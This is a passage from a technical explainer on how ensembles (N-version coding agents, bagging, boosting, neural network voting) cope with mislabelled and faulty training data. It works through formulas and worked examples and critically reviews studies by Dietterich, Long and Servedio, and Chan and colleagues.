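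Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, but voting could not remove mistakes shared by two programs in a trio. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a larger set of programming problems and found that voting delivered less than half of the gain it would have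 if the programs had failed independently.

### Choosing different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when the versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the failure probabilities of programs written with methods A and B, the probability that one of each fails on a random input is

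(average of θA(x)) × (average of θB(x)) + covariance of θA(x) and θB(x)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, it can also be negative, and joint failures are then rarer than if the methods failed independently.

Suppose that half of the photographs in a set were taken by day and half at night. Networks of type A are wrong about 10% of the day photographs and 50% of the night ones, and networks of type B have the opposite pattern. Both types are wrong 30% of the time, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, any two networks would both be wrong on 9% of the photographs. If the errors are independent only within the day photographs and within the night ones, two networks of type A are both wrong on 13% of the set, and a network of each type on 5%.

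This is an argument for building an ensemble from different architectures, but real methods may not differ in this way. When Littlewood and Miller compared the programs from the two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. A different method can also be worse, and its extra failures may then outweigh the benefit of failing on different inputs.

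The result also does not carry over directly from pairs to majority votes. If three identical networks are each wrong on 20% of the inputs, their vote is also wrong on 20%. Now suppose that each network is still wrong on 20%, but each pair shares only half of its errors, with both networks wrong on a different 10% of the inputs for each pair. Two networks are then wrong on 30% of the inputs, and the vote is wrong on all of these if the two choose the same wrong class. Littlewood and colleagues note that such cases exist, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three vote.

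### Variance and bias

Statisticians divide a model's error into two parts that respond differently to averaging. Training a network many times from different random starting weights gives many estimates of the probability that the same photograph shows a cat. Bias is the gap between the average of these estimates and the correct value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

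Averaging the estimates of several networks leaves the bias unchanged. If each of M members has variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / M

With seven uncorrelated members, the variance falls to a seventh of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 57%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50%.

Suppose a photograph of a cat resembles many training images, of which 57% are correctly labelled "cat" and 43% are mislabelled "dog". A network that learns these proportions will on average give "cat" a probability of 0.57, which is far below the correct value of 1 but still above one half. If the estimates of individual networks are normally distributed around 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.14, a single network classifies the photograph correctly 69% of the time. The average of seven networks is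 right 91% of the time if their estimates are uncorrelated, and 75% of the time if the correlation is 0.5.

If the proportions are reversed, with 57% of the similar images labelled "dog", a single network is right 31% of the time and the average of seven uncorrelated networks is right only 9% of the time. The wrong labels move the centre of the estimates past one half, and averaging brings the ensemble closer to that centre. Boosting can reduce bias as well as variance, but random label noise provably defeats a broad class of boosting methods.

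Whether a fault behaves like bias or variance depends partly on how many members it affects. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) replaced one member in ensembles of five handwritten-digit recognition networks with a network that had never seen three of the ten digits in training. The ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, and their accuracy fell by at most 0.16%. The other four members had learned all ten digits and could outweigh the damaged one. If all five had been trained without those three digits, averaging could not have enabled the ensemble to recognise them.

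Mislabelling faults usually reach every member of an ensemble because all the members train on the same dataset. Another set of random errors at the same rate would mislabel different images, so over many datasets the effect of the errors looks like variance. Within one ensemble, however, the members share the same errors, and different starting weights and architectures help only to the extent that they make the members respond to those errors differently.

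### How many wrong labels a vote can survive

The same reasoning gives a limit on the share of wrong labels that an ensemble can tolerate. Under symmetric mislabelling with fault rate τ and c classes, the true label remains more common than any one wrong label as long as

1 − τ > τ/(c − 1), which is the same as τ < (c − 1)/c

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten, and 97.7% for the 43 traffic sign classes. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, the true label still accounts for 20% of the total and each wrong one for about 8.9%. At 90%, all ten labels are equally common, as if each had been drawn at random, and they no longer contain any information.

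The limit also appears in theorems about training. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) deals with symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all c possible labels add up to the same constant. One example is the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Averaged over symmetric mislabelling, such a loss becomes

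(1 − τc/(c − 1)) × loss on the true label + a constant

The factor in front is positive whenever τ is below (c − 1)/c, so the classifier with the lowest loss on the mislabelled data also has the lowest loss on clean data. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, is not symmetric. But *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes another way to get a similar result, in which a classifier that estimates the probabilities of the noisy labels accurately enough still ranks the true class first.

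Voting tolerates less mislabelling when the errors depend on the class. If annotators who mislabel a cat always call it a dog, "cat" stays the most common label for cats only while fewer than half of them are mislabelled. Beyond 50%, ensemble members that learn the data perfectly will all call cats dogs. With ten classes of equal size, mislabelling 51% of the cats affects only 5.1% of all labels, yet an ensemble could misclassify the whole class.

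The 50% limit assumes that each image's true class is certain. Suppose instead that 70% of the images resembling an ambiguous one show cats and 30% show dogs. If 40% of the cats are mislabelled "dog" and all the dogs are labelled correctly, only 42% of these images (0.7 × 0.6) are labelled "cat" and 58% are labelled "dog". The most common label is therefore wrong, even though fewer than half of the cats are mislabelled. This can't happen under symmetric mislabelling, which shrinks the differences between the classes' shares of the labels but preserves their order.

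Fault rates can also vary from image to image, for example when some photographs are blurred. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* covers this case, provided wrong labels still spread evenly over the other classes. With c classes, the rate must stay below (c − 1)/c for every input, and the guarantee is exact only if some classifier in the family can reach zero loss on clean data. A low average rate therefore does not protect a group of images that are nearly all mislabelled.

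### Why real networks fail earlier

These limits apply to a learner that has unlimited data and always finds the most common label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states the first condition, that the best classifiers on noisy and clean data match in the limit of infinite data. With a finite dataset, chance can make a wrong label the most common among similar images.

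With ten classes, the factor in the loss formula falls to 0.44 when 50% of the labels are wrong and to 0.11 when 80% are. At 80%, the difference between a good classifier and a bad one is a ninth of its size on clean data, so seeing it as clearly would take roughly 81 (9²) times as much data.

With enough data, networks can still learn when the share of wrong labels is close to the limit. In Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST experiment with 100 random labels for each correct one, about 89% of all labels were wrong, just short of the 90% limit for ten classes. But in the chest X-ray experiment, accuracy collapsed with only 10% of labels wrong, far below the 50% limit for two classes.

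Memorisation breaks the second condition. Most photographs appear in a dataset once, with one label, so a network can find the most common label only by combining the labels of similar images. With 80% of the labels wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's network did this early in training, then lost most of its accuracy as it memorised individual labels.

Theorems about trained networks therefore cover much lower fault rates. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* cites a guarantee for a network with one hidden layer whose training is stopped early. The guarantee holds for noise probabilities up to 1/(4(c − 1)), where c is the number of classes, or 1/36 for ten classes. In practice, networks often tolerate more noise than has been proved.

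Voting can correct errors from memorised wrong labels only if the networks don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each network gives a new image the label of the training image it picks as most similar. If they all pick the same mislabelled image, they all repeat its error and voting changes nothing. If they pick different images, the true label can still win a plurality, because below the limit it remains the most common label. Bagging makes different picks more likely, because it leaves any given mislabelled image out of some members' training sets.

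## Bagging and boosting on mislabelled data

Bagging leaves each mislabelled example out of some members' training data, while boosting tends to give it extra weight. Two ensembles built from the same kind of model and the same faulty dataset can therefore respond to the faults in opposite ways.

### One wrong label in AdaBoost

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, gives every training example a weight. All the weights start out equal and add up to one. In each round, the algorithm trains a simple model on the weighted examples, then adds up the weights of the examples that this model misclassifies. The total is the weighted error, ε, and it determines how much the model's vote counts in the final ensemble:

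α = ½ × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α, divides the other weights by e^α, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. Afterwards, the misclassified examples hold half of the total weight, however few they are.

Suppose ten numbered photographs show cats (1 to 5) and dogs (6 to 10), and the snout length in each photograph equals its number. Photograph 3 shows a cat but has the label "dog". Each member of the ensemble is a rule with one threshold on snout length.

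The best rule in round 1 is "dog if the snout is longer than 5.5". It gives the true class of all ten photographs, but AdaBoost counts photograph 3 as an error because it is mislabelled "dog". The weighted error is 0.1, so α is 1.10 and e^α is 3. The weight of photograph 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other weights fall to 0.033 each. After rescaling, photograph 3 has 50% of the total.

| Photographs | True class | Label | Weight of each in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
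|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Cat | Cat | 10% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | Cat | Dog | 10% | 50% | 28.1% |
| 4, 5 | Cat | Cat | 10% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 6 to 10 | Dog | Dog | 10% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

With these weights, the best rule in round 2 is "dog if the snout is longer than 2.5". It matches the wrong label but misclassifies photographs 4 and 5, whose weights then rise to 25% each. The best rule in round 3 is "dog if the snout is shorter than 3.5", which gives the true class of only two of the ten photographs.

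The three votes have weights of 1.10, 1.04 and 0.64. On photograph 3, "dog" wins by 1.68 to 1.10. The ensemble now matches all ten labels, but it would classify a new cat with a snout length of 3 as a dog, while its first member alone would classify it correctly.

### What bagging leaves out

A bagging sample drawn from a dataset of n examples leaves out a particular example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, because each of the n independent draws misses it with probability 1 − 1/n. The logarithm of this probability is n × ln(1 − 1/n). When n is large, ln(1 − 1/n) is close to −1/n, so this logarithm is close to −1 and the probability is close to e⁻¹, or 36.8%. Small datasets give similar figures, with 34.9% for ten examples and 36.6% for a hundred.

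If bagging trains the same one-threshold rules on the ten photographs, about 35% of the samples contain no copy of photograph 3. A member trained on one of the other samples calls photograph 3 a dog only if its sample has at least as many copies of that photograph as of photographs 4 and 5 combined. Even if every tie produces the wrong answer, only about 36% of all members call it a dog, so a large ensemble votes "cat".

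Bagging helps with isolated errors, such as a single short-snouted cat labelled "dog". It does not reduce the overall share of wrong labels, because each sample has on average the same fault rate as the full dataset. If most short-snouted cats were labelled "dog", most of the samples would reproduce the error.

### Decision trees with up to 20% wrong labels

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) tested whether the two methods differ this way on real data. All the ensembles used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. Bagging and AdaBoost changed the training data for each tree. A third method, randomisation, trained every tree on all the data but picked each test at random from the 20 best candidates.

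On 33 public datasets with their original labels, AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than bagging on eight and less accurate on one. Dietterich then took nine datasets where some of the methods had differed and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to random wrong ones. Each cell below shows how many datasets the first method was significantly better on, then how many the second was. The rest were ties.

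| Wrong labels added | Bagging against AdaBoost | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 5 | 6 to 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 5% | 5 to 1 | 3 to 3 | 6 to 0 |
| 10% | 6 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 5 to 0 |
| 20% | 6 to 0 | 3 to 6 | 7 to 0 |

Adding 5% wrong labels reversed the ranking of bagging and AdaBoost. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets. Dietterich warns that the statistical test used for most of the datasets gives too many false positives, but such a consistent reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The test data had the same share of wrong labels as the training data, which shrinks the measured gaps between methods but should not change how the methods rank.

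Dietterich also tracked AdaBoost's weights on a set of thyroid records in which 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. The mislabelled examples soon held half of the total weight, and many of the trees did little better than random guessing.

Wrong labels made the bagged trees more diverse. Dietterich suggests, without having tested it directly, that a single mislabelled example can change a tree considerably, so trees whose samples leave out different mislabelled examples will differ. Randomised trees all train on every wrong label, and their diversity barely changed. They performed worse than bagging on five datasets and better on one at 5% noise, and worse on six and better on one at 10%.

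### Rare classes and varied algorithms

Wrong labels do more damage when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and 5% of the healthy patients are recorded as ill. The data then contain about 48 false cases and 50 real ones. Methods for unbalanced data usually increase the influence of the rare class, including the false cases.

In *Comparing Boosting and Bagging Techniques With Noisy and Imbalanced Data*, Khoshgoftaar, Van Hulse and Napolitano (2011) trained nearly four million models on two-class data with wrong labels and unbalanced classes. They used versions of boosting and bagging that resample the data to balance the classes, and scored the results on seven measures. Bagging generally did better, and they recommend it for such data.

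Bagging and boosting normally use a single learning algorithm. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, combined different ones. They grouped 20 algorithms by how often their predictions differed and took one from each of nine groups, including a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest. Their measure also counts two algorithms as different when both are wrong but choose different classes, a kind of disagreement that helps a plurality vote.

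Smith and Martinez used the nine algorithms in three ways. In the first, the algorithms simply voted. In the second, each algorithm predicted the labels of examples it had not trained on, and the researchers removed any example that half of the algorithms misclassified. In the third, they kept all the examples but gave less weight to those that more algorithms misclassified. AdaBoost gives misclassified examples more weight, whereas the second and third methods use misclassification as evidence that a label is wrong.

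The tests covered 54 datasets, with up to 40% of the training labels changed at random. All three versions were significantly more accurate than comparable methods that did not select for diversity. The vote also beat standard methods of handling wrong labels. But random changes are the easiest kind for such a filter to catch. If one type of cat is consistently labelled "dog", most of the algorithms may learn the error, and the filter will then keep the wrong labels and could remove correct ones.

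### Four examples that defeat boosting

AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially, so later researchers designed boosting methods whose weights grow more slowly, such as LogitBoost and MadaBoost. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that this change does not guarantee resistance to random label errors.

Their theorem concerns problems with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each base classifier hᵢ gives an input a score between −1 and 1, and the ensemble adds these up with voting weights αᵢ:

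F(x) = Σ αᵢhᵢ(x)

The sign of F(x) is the predicted class. The product y × F(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction matches the label y, and it is further from zero when the ensemble is more confident. The booster chooses voting weights to minimise the sum of φ(y × F(x)) over the training examples. The function φ, called the potential, must be convex and never increase, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approach zero for large margins. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z), and LogitBoost uses φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

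Long and Servedio constructed a dataset for every such potential and every rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%. Some weighted vote classifies each dataset perfectly, but the booster gets half the examples wrong after training on the flipped labels. Neither stopping the training early nor limiting the total voting weight in advance prevents this. The proof assumes that the booster sees the flipped labels in their exact proportions, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

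The dataset has only four examples, all truly in the positive class. The dataset depends on a small number γ, chosen to suit the potential and the flip rate. The table uses AdaBoost's potential, 10% flipped labels and γ = 0.05.

| Example | Copies | Score from first classifier | Score from second classifier | Ensemble's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
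| Puller | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Penaliser | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The first classifier alone gets all four examples right, but its score for the large-margin example is 20 times as high as for the others. Since a tenth of that example's labels are now negative, a large voting weight for the first classifier would make the loss on those labels very large. The booster gives it a weight of 1.27, which adds only 0.06 to the score of each of the other three examples.

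The booster can reduce the total potential further by using the second classifier. Increasing that classifier's weight raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's score. The total is lowest at a weight of 2.01, where both penalisers have negative scores, so the ensemble misclassifies them.

Long and Servedio ran a similar test with 4,000 examples and 21 binary features. A simple majority of the features gives the true class of every example. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error over 100 datasets was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

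The theorem shows only that every booster of this kind fails on some dataset, not that boosting fails on typical datasets. It does not apply to methods with non-convex potentials, such as BrownBoost. It also leaves open whether boosters can tolerate a low flip rate that depends on γ. Some boosters provably tolerate any rate of random flips below 50%. These methods arrange the base classifiers in a branching program, a flow chart whose paths can split and rejoin, instead of adding up scores.

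### The loss function or the model

Many researchers blamed the convex potential and tried replacing it. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) reviews several alternatives that avoid Long and Servedio's conditions. One is the sigmoid potential, 1/(1 + e^z), which levels off for badly misclassified examples. With enough data, uniform random label flips do not affect these methods, but some can be inaccurate even when all the labels are correct.

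Mazuelas and Álvarez propose a method that keeps the ensemble's scores between −½ and ½, so that no single example can have a very large influence. Their guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, including labels chosen by an attacker. It limits the extra error due to mislabelling to

2 × fault rate × distance between the voting weights

where the distance is between the weights the method learned and those it would have learned from unlimited clean data. With 5% wrong labels and a distance of 1, the limit is 10 percentage points. The guarantee becomes weaker as the distance grows, and separate terms cover the error from having limited data.

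Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the convex potential was not at fault. In the four-example dataset, the best solution would give every example the same moderate score of 1.10. This would classify all four correctly and reduce the average potential to 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the weights that the booster found. Although the potential is lower for this solution, no weighted sum of the two classifiers can produce it. A decision tree can, because it can give the same score to every input that reaches a leaf.

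To test this, Mansour and colleagues built a booster that can train several types of model with the same convex potentials. On Long and Servedio's data, weighted sums did no better than chance when γ was small, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions. But the analysis assumes that the training data include every possible input, so it does not address performance on new inputs. Flexible models such as deep trees can also memorise wrong labels. This result removes one reason to expect boosted trees to fail on noisy data, but does not show that they will work well.

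### Random forests and modern gradient boosting

Most boosting on tabular data now uses gradient boosting, in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each new tree tries to predict the ensemble's remaining errors. With the usual loss for two classes, an example's error is the difference between its label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability, so it can't exceed 1. At a margin of −3, an example has an error of 0.95, whereas AdaBoost's potential would give it an unscaled weight of 20. A single wrong label therefore can't dominate training as it did with the ten photographs. But its error stays large while the ensemble disagrees with it, so training still pushes later trees to fit it.

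In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to separate mislabelled examples from difficult ones by recording whether each example's error is positive or negative in every round. They expect a regular pattern from a difficult example and an erratic one from a mislabelled example. The method reduces the weight of the most erratic examples to 37% of what it would otherwise be. Su and colleagues exclude systematic mislabelling from their claims because its steady errors look like those of difficult examples.

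The old ranking of bagging above AdaBoost on noisy data does not reliably hold for modern methods. Recent studies have produced conflicting results when comparing gradient boosting with random forests, which combine bagging with random choices inside each tree. *Assessing the Robustness of Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Network Classifier* supports the old ranking. On 15 two-class datasets with up to 30% of labels wrong, boosting methods were the most sensitive to the errors and random forests were moderately robust. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, was more robust than either.

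Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found the reverse. They trained ten types of model to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families and randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels. The random forest was the least robust model, and its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM did slightly better, and a basic gradient boosting model did much better. The basic model and XGBoost work on the same principle and had similar accuracy on clean data, so differences in settings or implementation may matter as much as the choice between bagging and boosting. The study also used only one dataset, in which three families made up 97% of the programs.

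Random forests can be very stable when training data are mislabelled. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), a forest that classified genetic sequences began to change its predictions only when the probability of mislabelling reached about 75%.

People also use boosting differently now. In its tests with random labels, *TabICLv2* (2026) averages several CatBoost models trained on different parts of the data and stops each one early based on its performance on held-out examples. This averaging resembles bagging, and early stopping gives the models less time to memorise wrong labels.

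*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), the largest of the recent benchmarks, covers 22 models and 15 two-class datasets. CatBoost's average accuracy was 85.1% on the original labels and 83.6% with 30% to 40% of them flipped at random. Accuracy understates the damage because some of the datasets are very unbalanced, such as one on sepsis in which only 1.2% of the records are positive. A better measure is how often a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which fell from 84.0% to 78.8% for CatBoost. These results show that modern boosting can withstand many random errors, but the benchmark does not include a random forest, so they don't show whether bagging would do better.

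Jackson and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels, mostly in one direction, within one group in each dataset, such as patients living in poverty. This changed only about 7% of all labels, but it harmed many models more than much higher rates of random flips did. Some neural networks appeared more robust to these errors than boosting did, although their results varied more and depended on careful tuning.

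## Neural network ensembles trained on deliberately corrupted data

The seven networks that voted on the 70 km/h sign came from a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who also measured how often such votes were right across the full test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset. Unlike the members of a bagged ensemble, every network was trained on all the wrong labels, so voting could help only if different designs responded differently to the same faults.

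The table shows the ensemble's accuracy. The figures in brackets are its lead over the best single network in percentage points, and a minus sign means the single network did better.

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected faults | 98.8% (−0.2) | 90.3% (−2.5) | 92.4% (−2.3) |
| 30% duplicated | 98.8% (−0.2) | 86.9% (+2.4) | 92.0% (−1.2) |
| 30% removed | 98.7% (+1.6) | 82.0% (+2.7) | 88.3% (+1.8) |
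| 30% mislabelled | 97.6% (+2.3) | 79.9% (+7.2) | 91.6% (+2.6) |

The ensemble's largest lead over its best member was on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, where it scored 79.9% and the member scored 72.7%. It scored higher than its best member on all three datasets when labels were wrong or images were missing. Results were mixed when the data contained duplicates, and the ensemble always scored lower on clean data.

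With clean CIFAR-10 training data, the majority vote of the seven networks was right on 90.3% of the images. If the networks had erred independently, it would have been right on about 99.5%, even though the vote gives ResNet50, the best network, no more influence than the six weaker ones, whose accuracies ranged from 84.8% to 90.4%. The networks must therefore have made many of their errors on the same images.

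Mislabelling seems to add errors that overlap less between networks. With 30% of the training labels wrong, the best single network's score on CIFAR-10 was 20 points lower than with clean data, while the ensemble's was 10 points lower. A likely explanation is that the networks memorise wrong labels in different ways, and the vote removes mistakes that only a few of them make. Voting can't correct errors on images that most of the networks misclassify.

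The table is unfair to the ensemble in one respect, because the researchers identified the best single network from its test results. A developer has to choose a network beforehand and could easily choose badly. *Building Error-Resilient and Attack-Resilient ML-Enabled CPS*, a set of slides by Chan, Chen and colleagues about the group's work, marks the network with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the least resilient to 30% mislabelling.

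The ensemble's accuracy delta was lower than or similar to that of every individual network except when 80% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, the ensemble and all its members had trouble classifying the test images. An 80% error rate is still below the theoretical limit for evenly spread errors, so the data contained useful information, but too few networks learned it for a vote to work.

The ensemble's resilience also depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy delta was 3.3% with 10% of the labels wrong, 17.2% with 30% and 38.6% with 50%. On the traffic signs, the figures were 0.1%, 0.6% and 8.2%. Removing half of the training images had a much smaller effect, with accuracy deltas of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on the traffic signs.

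### Three, five or seven members

Chan and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles are more resilient, but with diminishing returns. They compared ensembles of three, five and seven networks at a 30% fault rate, starting with the three most resilient networks and adding the others in order of resilience.

They compared these ensembles using an index of how widely the votes spread across the classes, rather than by accuracy. The index is zero when all members agree. They calculated how much higher it was, on average, for images without a correct majority than for images with one. A large gap makes it easier to recognise a likely mistake from the votes alone. The gap grew more from three to five members than from five to seven.

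Part of this pattern is built into the index. Its highest possible value, which it reaches when every member votes for a different class, is

ln(number of members) / ln(number of classes)

With ten classes, the maximum is 0.48 for three members, 0.70 for five and 0.85 for seven, so each added pair raises it by less than the pair before. The order in which the researchers added networks also favours diminishing returns. On the traffic signs, the last two added were ResNet50 and the recurrent network, which were the least resilient of the seven.

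Diminishing returns are still plausible, because they occur even when all members are equally good and make errors independently. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three members, 83.7% with five and 87.4% with seven. But the experiment does not show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using three networks instead of seven.

### Five remedies on the same faults

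Voting is only one way to cope with faulty data. For *The Fault in Our Data Stars*, their 2022 study, Chan and colleagues surveyed about 200 papers and selected 50 that described techniques for tolerating faulty training data. They sorted these into five families and tested one technique from each:

- Label smoothing, which had rescued the X-ray network, normally divides the probability it takes from the labelled class evenly among all the classes. The version in the study, called label relaxation, allows an uneven division, so the network doesn't have to treat all the other classes as equally likely.
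- Label correction trains a second network alongside the main one to find and replace wrong labels. The second network needs some examples whose labels are known to be correct, so the researchers kept part of the training data free of injected faults.
- Robust loss replaces cross-entropy with a penalty that wrong labels distort less. The version in the study adds two penalties together. One pushes up the probability of the labelled class, and the other pushes down the probabilities of the remaining classes, because the first alone can leave a network undertrained.
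- Knowledge distillation trains one network, the teacher, and then uses its predicted probabilities together with the original labels to train another, the student. In this study, both had the same architecture.
- The ensemble took a majority vote among five networks: ConvNet, MobileNet, ResNet18, VGG11 and VGG16.

The researchers tested these techniques on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the chest X-rays, with 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data faulty. The next table shows the results for the X-ray example in which ResNet50's accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, along with each technique's accuracy on clean data. All figures except the ensemble's are for ResNet50.

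| Technique | Accuracy delta on X-rays, 10% mislabelled | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 39% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Ensemble | 5% | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Label smoothing | 5% | 93% | 96% | 91% |
| Knowledge distillation | 13% | 73% | 97% | 88% |
| Robust loss | 15% | 86% | 94% | 74% |
| Label correction | 29% | 91% | 86% | 78% |

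Across all the experiments, Chan and colleagues rank ensembles first and label smoothing second. The other techniques sometimes made models less resilient. On the traffic signs, distillation gave ResNet50 a clean accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy delta was 42% with 30% of the labels wrong and 55% with 50% wrong. An unprotected ResNet50 did better at both rates. According to the researchers, this is because the student can't filter out what the teacher has learned from wrong labels. Robust loss and label correction made ConvNet less resilient, which they attribute to its small number of layers.

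Label correction had the lowest accuracy delta of all the techniques when half of the labels in CIFAR-10 or the X-ray set were wrong. On the traffic signs, it had the second-highest. Chan and colleagues suggest that the technique's second network was too simple to handle the 43 classes of sign.

A simpler explanation for the X-ray result is that only label correction had clean examples to learn from. The task had two classes and half of the labels were flipped at random, so the faulty labels contained no information. Label correction's better result shows the value of a few trustworthy labels, but it is weak evidence of how the techniques compare when none of them has any.

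An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation per prediction as a single network. The other techniques add no computation at this stage because they use only one network to make the prediction. For training, the ensemble requires five runs, distillation takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and label smoothing adds very little time. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend label smoothing when resources are limited. In their slides, they nevertheless rank ensembles as requiring the least effort and label correction as requiring the most, which makes sense only if effort means the developer's work rather than computation.

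Chan and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a system could run two networks first and run the others only when those two give different outputs. This saves energy on easy inputs, but it misses any case where the first two networks make the same mistake.

### Voting on boxes

A classifier gives each image one label. An object detector has to find every object in an image, draw a box around it and name its class, so there are more ways for its training data to be wrong. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, injected five kinds of fault:

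- the wrong class, such as a bus labelled as a truck;
- a class from an entirely different group, such as a traffic light labelled as a person;
- a missing box;
- an extra box;
- a box in the wrong place and 30% too small.

The experiments used 11,544 training photographs of traffic, 3,296 chest X-rays and 1,600 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The ensemble combined two versions of YOLOv3, a fast detector that processes an image in a single pass, with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them.

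Voting is more complicated in object detection because two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box. An ensemble can keep every box that at least one member predicts, which produces many false alarms, or only the boxes that all members predict, which misses many objects. The researchers kept a box if most members predicted it.

They also devised a new score, object precision delta, because the usual measure treats all false detections alike. Mistaking a truck for a bus is usually less dangerous than mistaking it for a green traffic light. The new score counts a false detection as half an error if the predicted class belongs to the right group, and as two errors if it doesn't:

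precision = correct detections / (correct detections + weighted false detections)

If a detector makes one correct detection and one false detection, its ordinary precision is 0.5. Its weighted precision is 0.67 if it confused a bus with a truck and 0.33 if it confused a truck with a traffic light. The score combines these values over all the detections and leaves out objects that the detector trained on clean data got wrong. A higher score is better, despite the word "delta" in the name.

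In a first test, introducing one fault into each of 10% or 30% of the images made no significant difference. Most traffic photographs contain several objects, so at the 10% rate only 1.4% of all annotations were faulty. When the researchers instead corrupted 10% or 30% of all annotations, every fault type except extra boxes did substantial damage.

The ensemble's score was on average 34% higher than those of the individual detectors. In most conditions, it also did at least as well as two other remedies, a robust loss and a method that tries to correct inaccurate boxes. In the CARLA scenes, however, Faster R-CNN by itself scored higher than the ensemble for all five kinds of fault. Both YOLOv3 detectors did much worse than Faster R-CNN there, and together they could outvote it.

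The 34% figure is an average over all three detectors, including the weak ones, but a developer would want to know how the ensemble compares with the best one. Chan and colleagues also define robustness as the difference between a detector's scores with and without faults, but rank the methods by their scores with faults. A method can therefore rank high because it scored well to begin with rather than because it is resilient, a problem that accuracy delta was meant to solve for classifiers.

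The researchers also put the two rival remedies at a disadvantage by applying them only to Faster R-CNN. Before any faults were added, this was the weakest of the three detectors on the traffic photographs, scoring 34.6 on the usual measure, compared with 43.5 for the better version of YOLOv3. The box-correcting method raised Faster R-CNN's score to 44.3, above the ensemble's 42.5, and might have done even better with a stronger detector. The study therefore gives limited support to the claim in Chan's 2026 thesis that ensembles are the most widely applicable technique against training data faults.

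### An easier test for the ensemble

Accuracy delta makes the classification ensembles in the 2021 study look better than they are, because an ensemble's score covers only the images that every clean-trained member got right. One weak member can therefore exclude a large part of the test set. On the traffic signs, the recurrent network had a clean accuracy of 71.5%, so the ensemble's accuracy delta leaves out at least 28.5% of the images, while VGG16's own accuracy delta leaves out only the 5.3% that VGG16 got wrong.

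With 30% mislabelling, the ensemble's accuracy on the full traffic-sign test set was 91.6%, so it misclassified 8.4% of the images. Its accuracy delta was only 0.6%, which could be misread as meaning that it made almost no mistakes.

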